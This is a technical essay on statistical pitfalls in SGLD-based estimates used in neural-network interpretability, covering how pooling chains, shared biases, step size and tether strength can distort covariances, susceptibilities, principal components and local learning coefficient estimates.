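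Shrinkage can also distort comparisons between models. *Towards Spectroscopy* kept 100 draws per chain for every model, but took 55 steps between draws for Pythia-14M and 200 for Pythia-70M. With plain SGLD at those settings, per-chain averaging would underestimate variances along flat directions by about a fifth for Pythia-14M and 7% for Pythia-70M. The experiments used a preconditioner, which probably reduces both errors.

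Pooling makes the estimate noisier because it adds a term calculated from only a handful of chain means. For two unrelated observables with a standard deviation of 1, again with four chains of 100 draws and an autocorrelation time of 20, the standard error is about 0.13 with per-chain averaging and 0.15 with pooling. If the true covariance is 0.1, the shrinkage from per-chain averaging is only 0.02, much less than the random error under either rule. Four chains are common even for large models, and *Patterning in Practice* used four for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. When estimating weak covariances from so few chains, there is little reason to pool just to avoid the shrinkage.

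### When differences between chains belong in the covariance

The argument for pooling is stronger when the distribution has several regions and each chain explores only one. Agarwal and Vats demonstrate this using a distribution with two peaks, at −5 (70% of the probability) and 5 (30%). They started one chain at each peak. After 10,000 steps, neither chain had crossed to the other peak. After 100,000, both had explored the two peaks reasonably well.

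The true variance of this distribution is 21.85, nearly all of it due to the distance between the peaks. The variances around the separate peaks are 1 and 0.5, so per-chain averaging of the short chains would give about 0.75, missing 97% of the true variance. Pooling would give about 0.75 + 25 = 25.75, which is 18% too high but much closer. Differences between regions also contribute to covariances, because two losses that are both higher in one region than in another vary together over the whole distribution.

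However, pooling did well here partly because the chains were split evenly between the peaks, which is not far from the peaks' true 70/30 split of the probability. If the second peak had held only 1% of the probability, the true variance would have been about 2, but pooling the same two chains would still have given 25.75.

The earlier dataset shows what this does to a sign. Suppose that its two chains represent two regions and that a share p of the probability lies in the second. The true covariance is then

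−0.25 + 16 · p · (1 − p)

because the regions differ by 4 in both observables. It is −0.09 if p is 1%, +1.19 if p is 10% and +3.75 if p is 50%. The sign changes at about 1.6%. With four chains that never cross, the share of draws in the second region can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and pooling can only return −0.25, 2.75 or 3.75. If the true share is 1%, a single chain in the second region is enough to give a large covariance with the wrong sign.

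Chains that start at w* have no tendency to split between the starting region and other regions in the right proportions. Suppose each chain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the starting region at each step and rarely returns. About 18% of the chains will have left after 2,000 steps, and about 63% after 10,000. The pooled covariance then depends on how long the researcher runs the chains, even though the local posterior does not change.

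Repeated crossings are the best evidence that the proportions are right. If each chain crosses between the regions many times, its own covariance includes the difference between them, and averaging the per-chain covariances gives similar results to pooling the draws. If no chain crosses, the draws contain no reliable information about p.

Whether to use a shared mean also depends on the purpose of the estimate. Agarwal and Vats estimate how strongly successive draws are correlated so that researchers do not stop a run too early. If a shared mean makes the correlation look too strong, the only harm is a longer run. When they calculate the effective sample size, they keep each chain's own mean for the variance in the numerator, since a shared mean there could make the sample size look too large. For a BIF or a susceptibility, however, an overestimate can lead a researcher to credit the wrong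 training example just as easily as an underestimate can.

Averaging the per-chain covariances measures how the observables vary within the regions the chains sampled, but it does not solve the problem of stuck chains. In the dataset, −0.25 correctly describes the covariance inside either region. If the covariance is +0.3 in one region and −0.3 in the other, the average is 0 and describes neither. If the chains level off at quite different losses, an average of their covariances may be as misleading as a pooled covariance.

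### What published studies do

Kreer and colleagues pool their chains by stacking them and computing an ordinary sample covariance, with a single mean for each observable. They say they run several chains to cover the local posterior better, and pooling suits that aim if the chains cover it in the right proportions. They do not address this condition in their remark about duplicate draws.

Their retraining tests on CIFAR-10 show that a pooled BIF can make useful predictions, but it is unclear how much of this is due to pooling. One could find out with little compute by recomputing the BIF from the same saved losses with per-chain averaging. A large change in the score would mean that differences between the chains contribute much of the estimate.

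Baker and colleagues give a formula in their main text for the susceptibility from one chain, using that chain's own means, and then average the results over chains. Hitchcock and colleagues also average over chains, and they calculate a standard error from the spread between the separate estimates. They have already rejected settings under which the chains disagree, so a per-chain average is less likely to hide a serious disagreement.

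Pooling the chains would be a mistake in the experiments by Hitchcock and colleagues even if the sampling were perfect. Their susceptibilities involve two nested covariances. For the percolation model, they first calculate, at each draw, the covariance across examples between the number of occupied grid sites and the loss. They then calculate how this covariance varies with the overall loss from draw to draw. Each chain has its own evaluation examples, which create offsets between chains, and pooling would count these offsets as real differences between weight settings.

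Even small offsets can distort the estimates. In the model of colliding particles, nβ is 1,385 and each chain has 2,048 evaluation examples. If the LLC is 10 and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, the true variance of the loss over the local posterior is about 10/1,385², or 0.0000052. The variance of the offsets is 0.01/2,048, or 0.0000049, so pooling would nearly double the estimated variance of the loss.

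### A covariance with means from two posteriors

Baker and colleagues use a different formula in their code than in their main text. A susceptibility for an attention head requires restricted chains, in which only that head's weights move. Their code also uses full chains, in which every weight moves, to compute one of the two means.

Let X be the rise in the average loss above its value at w*, and let Y be the loss on one token minus the average loss. Write E_R for an average over the restricted chains and E_F for an average over the full ones. The estimate for the token is

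χ = −E_R[X · Y] + E_R[X] · E_F[Y]

An ordinary covariance would have E_R[Y] in the last place. Adding and subtracting E_R[X] · E_R[Y] separates the two parts:

χ = −Cov_R(X, Y) + E_R[X] · ( E_F[Y] − E_R[Y] )

The extra term is the head's average rise in loss, multiplied by the difference between the full and restricted means of Y. It does not shrink as the chains get longer, because the two are means over different distributions.

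An example shows how large the extra term can be. Let nβ be 30, as in their experiments, and suppose the LLC with only this head moving is 3. Then E_R[X] is 3/30, or 0.1, and in the quadratic case the variance of X is 3/30², or 0.0033. Suppose also that Y, measured from its value at w*, is always half of X in the restricted chains. In those chains, Y has a mean of 0.05 and a covariance with X of 0.0017, so the ordinary estimate is −0.0017. If the loss on this token rises by 0.5 more than the average loss when all the weights move, the extra term is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05), or 0.045, and the estimate becomes +0.043.

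Baker and colleagues interpret a negative standardised value as evidence that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one as evidence that it suppresses the token. In this example, the extra term can reverse the interpretation.

The mixture of posteriors comes from the definition of the observable, which is the rise in loss multiplied by a delta function. The delta function excludes every weight setting in which the rest of the network has moved, so averages that include the observable run over the restricted posterior. The average of Y alone runs over the full posterior because it does not include the delta function. The delta function also introduces a factor equal to the probability density that the full posterior assigns to the trained values of the other weights. Changing the data changes this density, and the extra term measures that change.

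The formula is thus consistent with the definition, apart from a constant factor, but it does not isolate the head's response. Baker and colleagues also describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the head's own LLC, and the right quantity for that interpretation is −Cov_R(X, Y) alone.

Before analysing the results, they standardise them by subtracting each head's average over all tokens and rescaling. This removes anything that is the same for every token. They point out that it cancels the part of the covariance that involves only the average loss, and this is true for an ordinary covariance. But the extra term varies from token to token, because moving all the weights worsens some predictions much more than others, so subtracting the average does not fully remove it.

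A network can often predict the end of a word or the continuation of a repeated phrase with confidence, so disturbing its weights can raise those losses a lot. The start of a new word is hard to predict anyway, so its loss has less room to rise. The extra term would then plausibly be positive for word endings and repeated phrases and negative for word starts. Baker and colleagues find this same broad pattern in most heads and interpret it as the model having learned to divide text into words. Real covariances could also produce this pattern, but the extra term is an alternative explanation that one should rule out.

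E_F[Y] is also the same for every head, since the full chains do not depend on which head is studied. If E_F[Y] is much larger than E_R[Y], the extra term adds nearly the same pattern of tokens to every head, and a principal component analysis would tend to find that pattern as its first component. *Towards Spectroscopy*, which computes susceptibilities in a similar way, standardises each head and then subtracts from every token's values their average over the heads. This should reduce the effect, because it removes most of a pattern that all heads share, whether the pattern comes from the extra term or from the network itself.

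One of the checks that Baker and colleagues report cannot show whether the problem is present. They compared the susceptibility to a whole dataset with the average of its per-token susceptibilities, and found a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.79, close to the 10 they expected. The extra term for a dataset is also the average of the extra terms for its tokens, up to the same factor, so the two quantities would agree equally well with or without it.

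A more direct check is to calculate −Cov_R(X, Y) from the restricted chains alone. This requires no further sampling, because the code already measures the token losses at those draws to obtain E_R[X · Y]. It also removes the random error in E_F[Y], which all the heads share. In the numerical example, an error of 0.05 in E_F[Y] would change the estimate by 0.005, three times the size of the covariance. Running more restricted chains would not reduce this error.

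## Effects on correlations, principal components and rankings

Researchers usually convert a covariance matrix to correlations, extract its principal components or rank its entries to find the most influential training examples. Each step can magnify a disagreement between chains that looked harmless in the matrix.

### Two ways to average a correlation

A covariance can be large because two losses move together closely or because one of them varies a lot. Kreer and colleagues point out that high-variance examples can dominate the raw BIF, so for their visualisations they divide each covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

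With several chains, one can compute a correlation inside each chain and average the results, or average the covariances and variances first and divide once. Suppose there are two chains, and both observables have the same variance within a chain:

| | Variance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chain B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging the correlations gives 0.4. Dividing the average covariance by the average variance gives 0.4/5, or 0.08.

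The first number is the correlation in a typical chain, with every chain counted equally. The second is the correlation over all draws after subtracting each chain's means. It weights chains by their variance, so chain B counts nine times as much as chain A, and the result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08.

Which method is better depends on why the variances differ. If chain B has a large variance because its sampler was unstable, the second method lets the faulty chain determine the result. If chain A has a small variance because it barely moved, the first method gives it too much weight. In the extreme case, a chain whose losses hardly change contributes a correlation that is mostly measurement noise. Long chains that sample the same distribution have similar variances, so the two methods should nearly agree. A large gap between them suggests that the chains are too short or sample different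 distributions.

Averaging the chains' variances and covariances before normalising can give a correlation lower than in any of the chains. Suppose two observables have variances of 1 and 9 in one chain and 9 and 1 in the other, with a correlation of 0.8 in both. The covariance is 2.4 in both chains and each observable's average variance is 5, so the combined correlation is 2.4/5 = 0.48.

Pooling the draws, as Kreer and colleagues do, also includes the differences between chain means. If the means of both observables in the first example are 6 higher in chain B than in chain A, pooling adds 9 to the covariance and to each variance, so the pooled correlation is 9.4/14, or 0.67.

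### How disagreement becomes a principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combination of observables with the largest variance, then the next largest among combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights in a combination are called its loadings. For chains of equal length, the earlier split of the pooled covariance becomes, in matrix form,

**S** = average of **S**_c + (1/C) · Σ **d**_c **d**_cᵀ

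where **S**_c is the covariance matrix inside chain c, and **d**_c lists how far the chain's means are from the overall means.

Each product **d**_c **d**_cᵀ adds variance in only one direction. The vectors **d**_c sum to zero, so the others determine the last one, and the between-chain term has rank at most C − 1. Four disagreeing chains can therefore create up to three strong but spurious components, and the fifteen chains that Kreer and colleagues ran on ImageNet could create up to fourteen. The bound applies to their BIF because they measure all the losses on the same draws.

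Such a component can be strong even when the chains nearly agree on each observable, because the small gaps add up. Suppose two chains of 1,000 independent draws record 1,000 unrelated losses, each with a variance of 1, and the chain means differ by 0.2 in every loss, up for some and down for others. R-hat is about 1.009 for each loss, which is below a threshold of 1.01. But the between-chain term has a variance of 1,000 × 0.2²/4, or 10, along a single direction, while random scatter alone would give the largest component a variance of only about 2.9. The first principal component would therefore mostly reflect the disagreement between the chains, and a researcher could probably find some interpretation for the examples with its most positive and most negative loadings.

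Short chains can have this problem even when they sample the same distribution. If four chains have ten effective draws each and the variance is spread over many directions, chance differences between the chain means put about 2.5% of the total variance into each of three directions.

The rank limits how many extra components can appear, but the genuine components can also change direction as they mix with the spurious ones. To test a component **v**, one can calculate the share of its variance that comes from differences between chains:

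between-chain share = **v**ᵀ**Bv** / **v**ᵀ**Sv**

**B** is the second term in the formula for **S**. In the example, the share is 10/11, or 91%. A plot of each draw's score on the component, coloured by chain, would show two separate clusters.

### Why susceptibility matrices are different

A susceptibility matrix has a row for each token and a column for each component of the network, such as an attention head. If the heads shared draws, pooling would add errors built from the same C − 1 patterns to every column. But each head has its own chains, so each column can have its own error pattern. A matrix of eight heads can therefore contain eight unrelated patterns, and the limit of three does not apply.

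*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) also estimates susceptibilities from averages over the restricted and full distributions. It leaves out a ratio of normalising constants that would be too hard to estimate in most networks. Leaving it out does not affect a PCA on standardised columns, because the ratio is the same for every entry in a column.

One advantage of separate runs is that their independent errors make the columns less alike, so the errors cannot produce a pattern that all heads share. Baker and colleagues analysed the two layers of their transformer separately, after standardising each column. The first component explained 95.34% of the variance in one layer and 99.14% in the other, with similar loadings on all eight heads. These figures imply average correlations between heads of about 0.95 and 0.99. Independent sampling errors would have lowered these correlations.

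An error shared by all heads, such as one in the mean over the full chains, could instead have raised the correlations. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the first component is an artefact.

A general sensitivity to disturbed weights may account for much of a dominant first component, so its dominance is not evidence of learned structure. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed both layers of the same transformer together. The first component explained 98.81% of the variance after 900 training steps and 95.19% at the end of training, after about 50,000 steps. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, the first component explained 71% for Pythia-14M under the local posterior and 87% when only the Gaussian tether remained.

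The more specific findings depend on the smaller components, which are more vulnerable to sampling error. In the second layer of Baker and colleagues' model, the components after the first together explain 0.86% of the variance. If independent errors accounted for 0.5% of the variance in each column, they would make up about half of this remainder. Subtracting the average over heads, as *Towards Spectroscopy* does, leaves the part of the data most affected by noise.

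In an appendix, Baker and colleagues tested the stability of their components by redrawing the 20,000 tokens from each dataset ten times. The loadings on heads and the types of token in each component varied little, so the components probably don't come from an unlucky choice of tokens. But they used the same chains each time, so an error in the chains would have recurred in all ten analyses.

The second component matched the induction circuit in all four training runs, which is better evidence on this point because each trained model needed new chains. If every division of eight heads into two groups were equally likely, the chance of getting the right one in a single layer would be about 1 in 127. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain why the heads were correctly grouped in both layers of all four models.

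A second analysis used the susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 training checkpoints, again with separate sampling at each. Its first three components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance, and they also distinguished the induction heads from the other second-layer heads. The component that Baker and colleagues associate with the induction circuit is therefore probably not a sampling artefact, even though it explains little of the variance.

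### Repeating the analysis for each chain

A more direct check is to run the PCA separately on each chain. When all observables share the same draws, this removes the between-chain term completely, since each chain has only one set of means. A component that appears in the pooled analysis but in none of the separate ones probably reflects a difference between chains.

One chain per head is enough to build a table for a susceptibility matrix, so four chains per head give four tables that share no restricted chains. Chains from different heads can be matched in any way because the runs are unrelated. If the estimator also uses full chains, each table needs its own full chain. Otherwise, an error in the shared mean will make the tables look more consistent than they are.

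The separate tables are noisier than the merged one, so imperfect agreement is not necessarily a failure. Suppose that a column from one chain has a correlation r, across tokens, with the same column from another. If the errors are independent, the share of variance in the average of C chains that is not sampling error is

reliability = C · r / (1 + (C − 1) · r)

With r = 0.5 and four chains, the reliability is 0.8. This may be enough for the first principal component but not for one that explains 0.39% of the variance.

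Comparing components one by one can exaggerate the disagreement, because sampling error easily mixes components with similar variances. In the combined analysis by Wang and colleagues, the fifth and sixth components explained 0.28% and 0.22% of the variance. If sampling error added a covariance between them equal to 0.03% of the total variance, both would rotate by 22.5 degrees. The same error between the first and second components would rotate them by only about 0.02 degrees.

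It is therefore better to compare the subspaces that several components span together. If **u**₁ to **u**_k are the first k components from one chain and **v**₁ to **v**_k those from another, all of length 1, then

overlap = (1/k) · Σ_i Σ_j (**u**_i · **v**_j)²

The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, even if individual components have rotated within it or changed sign. For random subspaces it averages k/p, where p is the number of observables. With two components and eight heads, this is 0.25.

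A comparison of principal components between chains should leave out a dominant first component. If two chains share that component but have unrelated second components, the overlap still averages 0.57.

### Leaving out one chain at a time

Leave-one-chain-out analysis repeats the merged calculation C times, omitting a different chain each time, to show whether a result depends on a single chain. If three chains resemble chain A in the earlier example and a fourth resembles chain B, the normalised average gives a correlation of 0.2. Removing the fourth chain raises it to 0.8, while removing any one of the others lowers it to about 0.15.

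The same results provide an error bar, known as the jackknife standard error:

standard error = √( ((C − 1)/C) · Σ (θ₍c₎ − θ̄)² )

where θ₍c₎ is the estimate without chain c and θ̄ is the average of these estimates. In the example it is 0.49, so the correlation of 0.2 is practically uninformative. The formula also works for the overlap with a known circuit or the loading on a particular head, provided one first fixes the arbitrary sign of the component.

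Leave-one-out results tend to be similar even when the chains differ, because the results are computed from overlapping sets of chains. With four chains, any two of these sets share two of their three chains. Similar leave-one-out results are therefore weaker evidence that the chains agree than similar results from each chain separately.

### How stable are the top-ranked examples?

Rankings are especially sensitive to noise because sorting puts entries with large positive errors near the top. With 100 effective draws, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1. If 47,500 training images had no real correlation with a query and their errors were independent, the highest estimated correlation would still be about 0.4.

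In practice, the errors are not independent, because all the losses come from the same draws. Similar images tend to have similar losses, so a chance association with the query can raise a whole group of them in the ranking. A list full of similar images can therefore look meaningful even when its association with the query is due to chance.

One can test a list of top-ranked examples by ranking the examples separately in each chain and counting how many each pair of chains shares in the top k. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 examples share 0.1 examples on average. Reporting each example's score, error bar and the number of chains that place it in the top k also helps, because the difference in score between tenth and eleventh place is often negligible.

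A rank correlation over all the examples is less useful here. If ten examples have a strong influence and the other 990 have none, two chains can agree perfectly on the top ten and still have a rank correlation of about 0.03.

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC for four query images. For three of them, both methods gave the same most influential training image, but the signs of the influences sometimes differed. For a picture of a lemon, the BIF implied that training on oranges would lower the loss, while EK-FAC implied the opposite. Kreer and colleagues suggest that oranges help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

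Comparing the sign of each score across the fifteen chains could show whether sampling noise is a plausible alternative explanation. If the sign were random in each chain, all fifteen would have a 1 in 16,384 chance of agreeing. The lowest-ranked images probably need this check more, because their BIF scores were typically about a tenth the size of the highest ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses a single chain throughout and reports that this was sufficient. A single chain may be enough to detect anomalies on average, but it cannot show which individual scores would change in another run. Comparing the two halves of the chain gives a partial check, although both halves would miss any region the chain never reached.

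A ranking can also be stable for an uninteresting reason, such as differences in the size of the components' weights. Ji and colleagues measured the response of 144 network components to SGLD and compared it with a distance-based measure. The median rank association was 0.605 after they controlled for the checkpoint and the overall loss. It fell to 0.456 when they also controlled for the size of each component's weights, so some of the association reflected weight size.

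*The Loss Kernel* (2025), which studies covariances between the losses on different inputs, reports a similar problem with image labels. At some sampler settings, noise in the network's final-layer weights raises or lowers the losses of all inputs with the same label together. Inputs with the same label would then tend to rank as closely related in every chain with those settings, even if the network processes them quite differently.

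## When the chains agree and the estimate is still wrong

Comparing chains can reveal only the errors that differ between them. Write the estimate from chain c as

λ_c = λ + b + e_c

where λ is the true value, b is an error common to all the chains and e_c is the chain's own random error. Averaging over C chains divides the variance of the random errors by C but leaves b as it was. Because b cancels in every difference between chains, the standard error does not depend on it. If b is −8 and the random errors have a standard deviation of 4, one chain is typically off by 8.9, four chains by 8.2 and a hundred chains by 8.0. An error in the baseline loss is of this kind. Other shared errors come from the sampler, the starting point and the definition of the local posterior.

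### An unsettled start in every chain

Suppose that the burn-in was slightly too short, so the first 10% of the kept draws lie below the rest. In each of two losses they are lower by two noise deviations, meaning two standard deviations of the settled draws. The losses are otherwise unrelated. When a fraction f of the draws is lower by D_a in one loss and by D_b in the other, the covariance increases by

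f · (1 − f) · D_a · D_b = 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36

in units of the noise variance. The same calculation raises each variance from 1 to 1.36, so two unrelated losses now have a correlation of 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26.

Every chain gives this result, apart from random error. Pooling the chains and averaging the per-chain estimates both give 0.36, and adding more chains only reduces the random error around that value. The BIF would be −0.36, which suggests that training on one example lowers the loss on the other.

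Ordinary R-hat stays near 1.00, as it does for any drift that the chains share. With four long chains, split R-hat is about 1.017, which fails a threshold of 1.01 but passes one of 1.05. A drift half as large gives a split R-hat of only 1.005 but still produces a correlation of 0.08. Cross-chain covariance reveals the drift more directly, because it is 0.36 instead of zero.

A small shared correlation matters more when there are many losses. If a thousand unrelated losses all have the smaller drift, the first principal component has a variance of about 91, while the others each have a variance of 1. This component explains 8% of the total variance and appears in every chain, so repeating the PCA on each chain separately would wrongly confirm it.

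The LLC hardly changes, because even the larger drift lowers the average loss by only 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. For an LLC of 100, whose draws have a standard deviation of 10 in the quadratic case, this is an error of 2%. A burn-in long enough for the LLC may therefore be too short for a BIF computed from the same draws.

### Step size and minibatches

SGLD replaces a continuous random motion with finite steps, and the steps make the draws spread out too far. In a quadratic direction with curvature μ, let κ = nβμ + γ be the combined pull of the loss and the tether. The correct variance is 1/κ. With exact gradients, the SGLD update settles at

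variance = (1/κ) · 1/(1 − εκ/4)

and diverges when εκ reaches 4. Baker and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.001) make the variance 8% too large in a flat direction. If the network had a direction with a curvature of 100, the variance there would be 5.7 times too large, and the direction would add 2.6 to the LLC estimate when it should add 0.45.

The usual diagnostics would look excellent, with a flat trace, a high effective sample size and an R-hat of 1.00. In that steep direction, each step multiplies the displacement from w* by −0.65, so the chain jumps back and forth across the valley, and within a few steps its position is only weakly correlated with where it started.

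One way to detect the problem is to halve the step size and run the chains again. In this example the direction's contribution falls from 2.6 to 0.77. The acceptance probability, which Lau and colleagues recommend calculating, needs no second run. For a step from w to w′ under the local posterior p, it is

acceptance = min( 1, [ p(w′) · q(w | w′) ] / [ p(w) · q(w′ | w) ] )

q(w′ | w) ∝ exp( −‖w′ − w − (ε/2) · ∇log p(w)‖² / (2ε) )

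In the example, this direction alone reduces the average acceptance to about 0.7. The acceptance formula printed in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) has two errors. It swaps the values of p in the ratio and gives log p the wrong sign. These errors cancel in the ratio but not in the gradient inside q. The formula also uses a convention where the same ε means a step twice as large, so anyone applying it to the SGLD update has to halve ε first.

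Minibatches add a second error. If the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation s along some direction, minibatches of m examples increase the variance there by a fraction of about

ε · (nβ)² · s² / (4m)

For their largest language model, Kreer and colleagues used an nβ of 2,000, minibatches of 64 and a step size of 8 × 10⁻⁷. If s is 1, the excess is 1.3% at that step size and would be 16% at 10⁻⁵. Giving each chain its own minibatches makes the chains independent but does not reduce the excess, because each chain still receives the same amount of gradient noise. The excess also varies with direction, so it can change the relative sizes of covariances as well as their overall scale.

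### Chains that move at the same pace

Chains with the same start and step size also spread out at the same rate. Suppose a network has a thousand directions in which nβμ is 100, γ is 1 and the step size is 10⁻⁵. These directions should contribute 495 to the LLC, but after 500 steps the variance in each has reached only 40% of its final value. If the researcher keeps the last 100 steps, four chains might give 172, 181, 176 and 190.

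The chains agree to within about 10% because chance differences largely average out over a thousand directions. The climb in the trace would be easy to see if losses were measured on a fixed evaluation set. With fresh minibatches and a scatter of 40 in the LLC values, R-hat is about 1.02 and split R-hat about 1.04. Both are below the threshold of 1.1 that is common in work on the LLC, even though the estimate is less than two-fifths of the true value.

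Longer chains can have a similar problem with separate regions. If a chain has a 1 in 20,000 chance per step of leaving the region around w*, four chains of 1,000 steps all stay there in 82% of experiments. Suppose that the other region has 10% of the probability and that two losses are both two noise deviations lower in it. By the same arithmetic as for burn-in, the difference between regions contributes 0.36 to the covariance, but here that contribution is real, and the estimate omits it when all four chains stay around w*.

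Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants the LLC of the valley around w* may prefer chains that never leave it. The derivation of the BIF assumes an average over the whole local posterior, so a BIF estimate should include the missing 0.36.

### A different tether gives a different answer

Even with perfect sampling, the estimate depends on the choice of γ and nβ. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this for γ, although they leave it out of their notation. An example with quadratic losses shows how much γ can matter. Suppose nβ is 30. Network A has 100 directions with a curvature of 10 and 1,000 with a curvature of 0.1, while network B has 200 directions with a curvature of 10. All other directions are flat.

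| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| True LLC | 550 | 100 |
| Estimate with γ = 1 | 425 | 100 |
| Estimate with γ = 300 | 30 | 50 |

The stronger tether almost removes the contribution of A's thousand shallow directions and reverses the order of the two networks. Chains could agree perfectly at either setting. Comparisons between similar networks, like those Lau and colleagues made for ResNet18, are safer than absolute values, but the table shows that they can also be wrong if the networks differ mainly in their shallow directions.

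Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose these settings for the BIF. Repeating an analysis at two or three values of γ shows whether the conclusion depends on γ, but it does not identify the right value.

### Why the convergence theorems do not help

A theorem that SGLD converges to the local posterior would at least limit the sampling errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) reviewed the existing theorems in *From Global to Local* and found that their assumptions are probably incompatible with neural network landscapes. Most of the theorems require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the distance travelled. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient can grow like the distance to the power 2M − 1. The assumption holds only for a single layer, which is also the only case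 without degenerate critical points.

There are negative results as well. Work going back to 1996 shows that Langevin sampling with a fixed step size can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. The one-weight loss w⁴ shows how. Without noise or a tether, the SGLD update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ · (1 − 2ε · nβ · wₜ²)

If |w| exceeds 1/√(ε·nβ), each step overshoots zero and lands farther from it on the other side. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the limit is about 1.18. A chain that reaches 1.5 goes to −3.4, then to 51, then to about −190,000.

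Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a chain that runs forever will eventually cross the limit. But typical draws in this example are only about 0.035 from zero, so a crossing within any realistic run is extremely unlikely. This may be part of why SGLD gives useful estimates in practice. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard its success as an open theoretical problem, so for now the evidence has to come from experiments. They suggest looking for guarantees about sampling near w* instead of over the whole space.

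### SGLD and an exact sampler on a small network

The first such comparison used the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which computes gradients over the full dataset and accepts each proposed step with the probability given above. Given enough time, it samples the correct distribution.

Furman and Lau ran both samplers on a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. They generated the labels with randomly chosen weights, which they used as w* for both samplers, and varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers' LLC estimates agreed at every size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets because it used minibatches of 32.

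This is good evidence that minibatches did little harm in that network. It is weaker evidence on whether the chains were long enough, because both samplers started at w* with a step size of 10⁻⁵. With γ at 1, as in the SGLD runs, the variance in a nearly flat direction takes about 300,000 SGLD steps to reach 95% of its final value. Rejecting bad steps does not make a chain explore faster, so both algorithms could have missed the same directions. The network also had only about 800 weights. A full-gradient sampler is too slow for the networks researchers usually study, so they can't simply repeat the test on a large language model.

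### The deep linear network benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland instead compared samplers on deep linear networks, whose LLCs they could calculate exactly. The networks fell into four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Those in the largest class had 2 to 40 layers, each 500 to 3,000 units wide. The experiments used a dataset of a million examples, minibatches of 500 and γ = 1. They ran a single chain of 50,000 steps on each network, starting from the true weights, and discarded the first 90% of the steps. They chose to test more networks rather than run several chains on each.

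The comparison covered five samplers. One was plain SGLD. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD add an adaptive preconditioner to it, and AdamSGLD also averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC and SGNHT give the weights momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

For each sampler and step size, Hitchcock and Hoogland plotted the mean and standard deviation of the relative error,

relative error = (estimated LLC − true LLC) / true LLC

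along with the share of runs that ended in NaN. The mean error is the part that running more chains would not remove. The standard deviation includes the random error of single chains as well as real differences in bias between networks. Their printed formula also takes the baseline loss from only the first minibatch, which could add to the scatter for every sampler.

Every sampler had a mean error close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a low mean error with less scatter. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

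A zero mean error at one step size is weak evidence of good sampling. Steps that are too small underestimate the LLC and steps that are too large overestimate it, so the error passes through zero somewhere in between. For example, suppose there are two quadratic directions, with κ = 10,000 and κ = 1, a weak tether, and a chain of 50,000 steps of which only the last tenth is kept. At a step size of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, the steep direction contributes about 12% too much and the shallow one about 12% too little. These errors cancel in the total, but a covariance that depends mainly on one of the directions would still be wrong. The width of the range of step sizes that give accurate estimates is therefore more informative than the best result at a single step size. Adaptive samplers can widen this range by taking small steps along steep directions and large steps along shallow ones, if these directions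 roughly line up with individual weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often the estimates put two networks in the correct order. The adaptive samplers again did better, and their ordering became reliable at smaller step sizes than their values did. This is encouraging for studies that only compare LLCs, but the networks in each class varied greatly in depth and width. Successive checkpoints of one network can have much closer LLCs and may be harder to order.

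#### More and less degenerate solutions

A deep linear network can fit the data perfectly with infinitely many weight settings, and their LLCs differ. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest of these LLCs. In earlier tests, Furman and Lau compared estimates at randomly chosen solutions with this lowest value. They expected the two to be close but acknowledged that they did not know this. The revised benchmark instead constructs weights whose own LLC is known. "Special" solutions are the most degenerate and have the lowest LLC. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate. Their LLCs take much longer to compute, so this comparison used networks with two to five layers and at most 50 units per layer.

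The ranking of the samplers changed on these small networks, with SGHMC and SGNHT performing best overall. Plain SGLD did well at generic solutions but underestimated the LLC at special ones, and larger steps mostly led to more numerical failures. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, even though their estimates varied less there.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. The adaptive step size is one possible cause. When the step size depends on the current weights, the update needs an extra term to sample the right distribution, and their pseudocode for both samplers omits it. Whatever the cause, several RMSPropSGLD chains on such a network would probably agree on a value that is too high.

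The benchmark also leaves out some kinds of degeneracy. In deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, this is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, but its LLC is 1/4 rather than 1/2. The benchmark contains no degeneracy of this kind, though a nonlinear network may well contain it.

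#### Failures that are easy to see

When the step size is too large, a sampler that breaks down completely is safer than one that still returns a believable number. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD gave estimates orders of magnitude larger than half the number of weights, the highest possible LLC, and its loss traces had large spikes. AdamSGLD got worse gradually, with no obvious sign of the problem in its traces.

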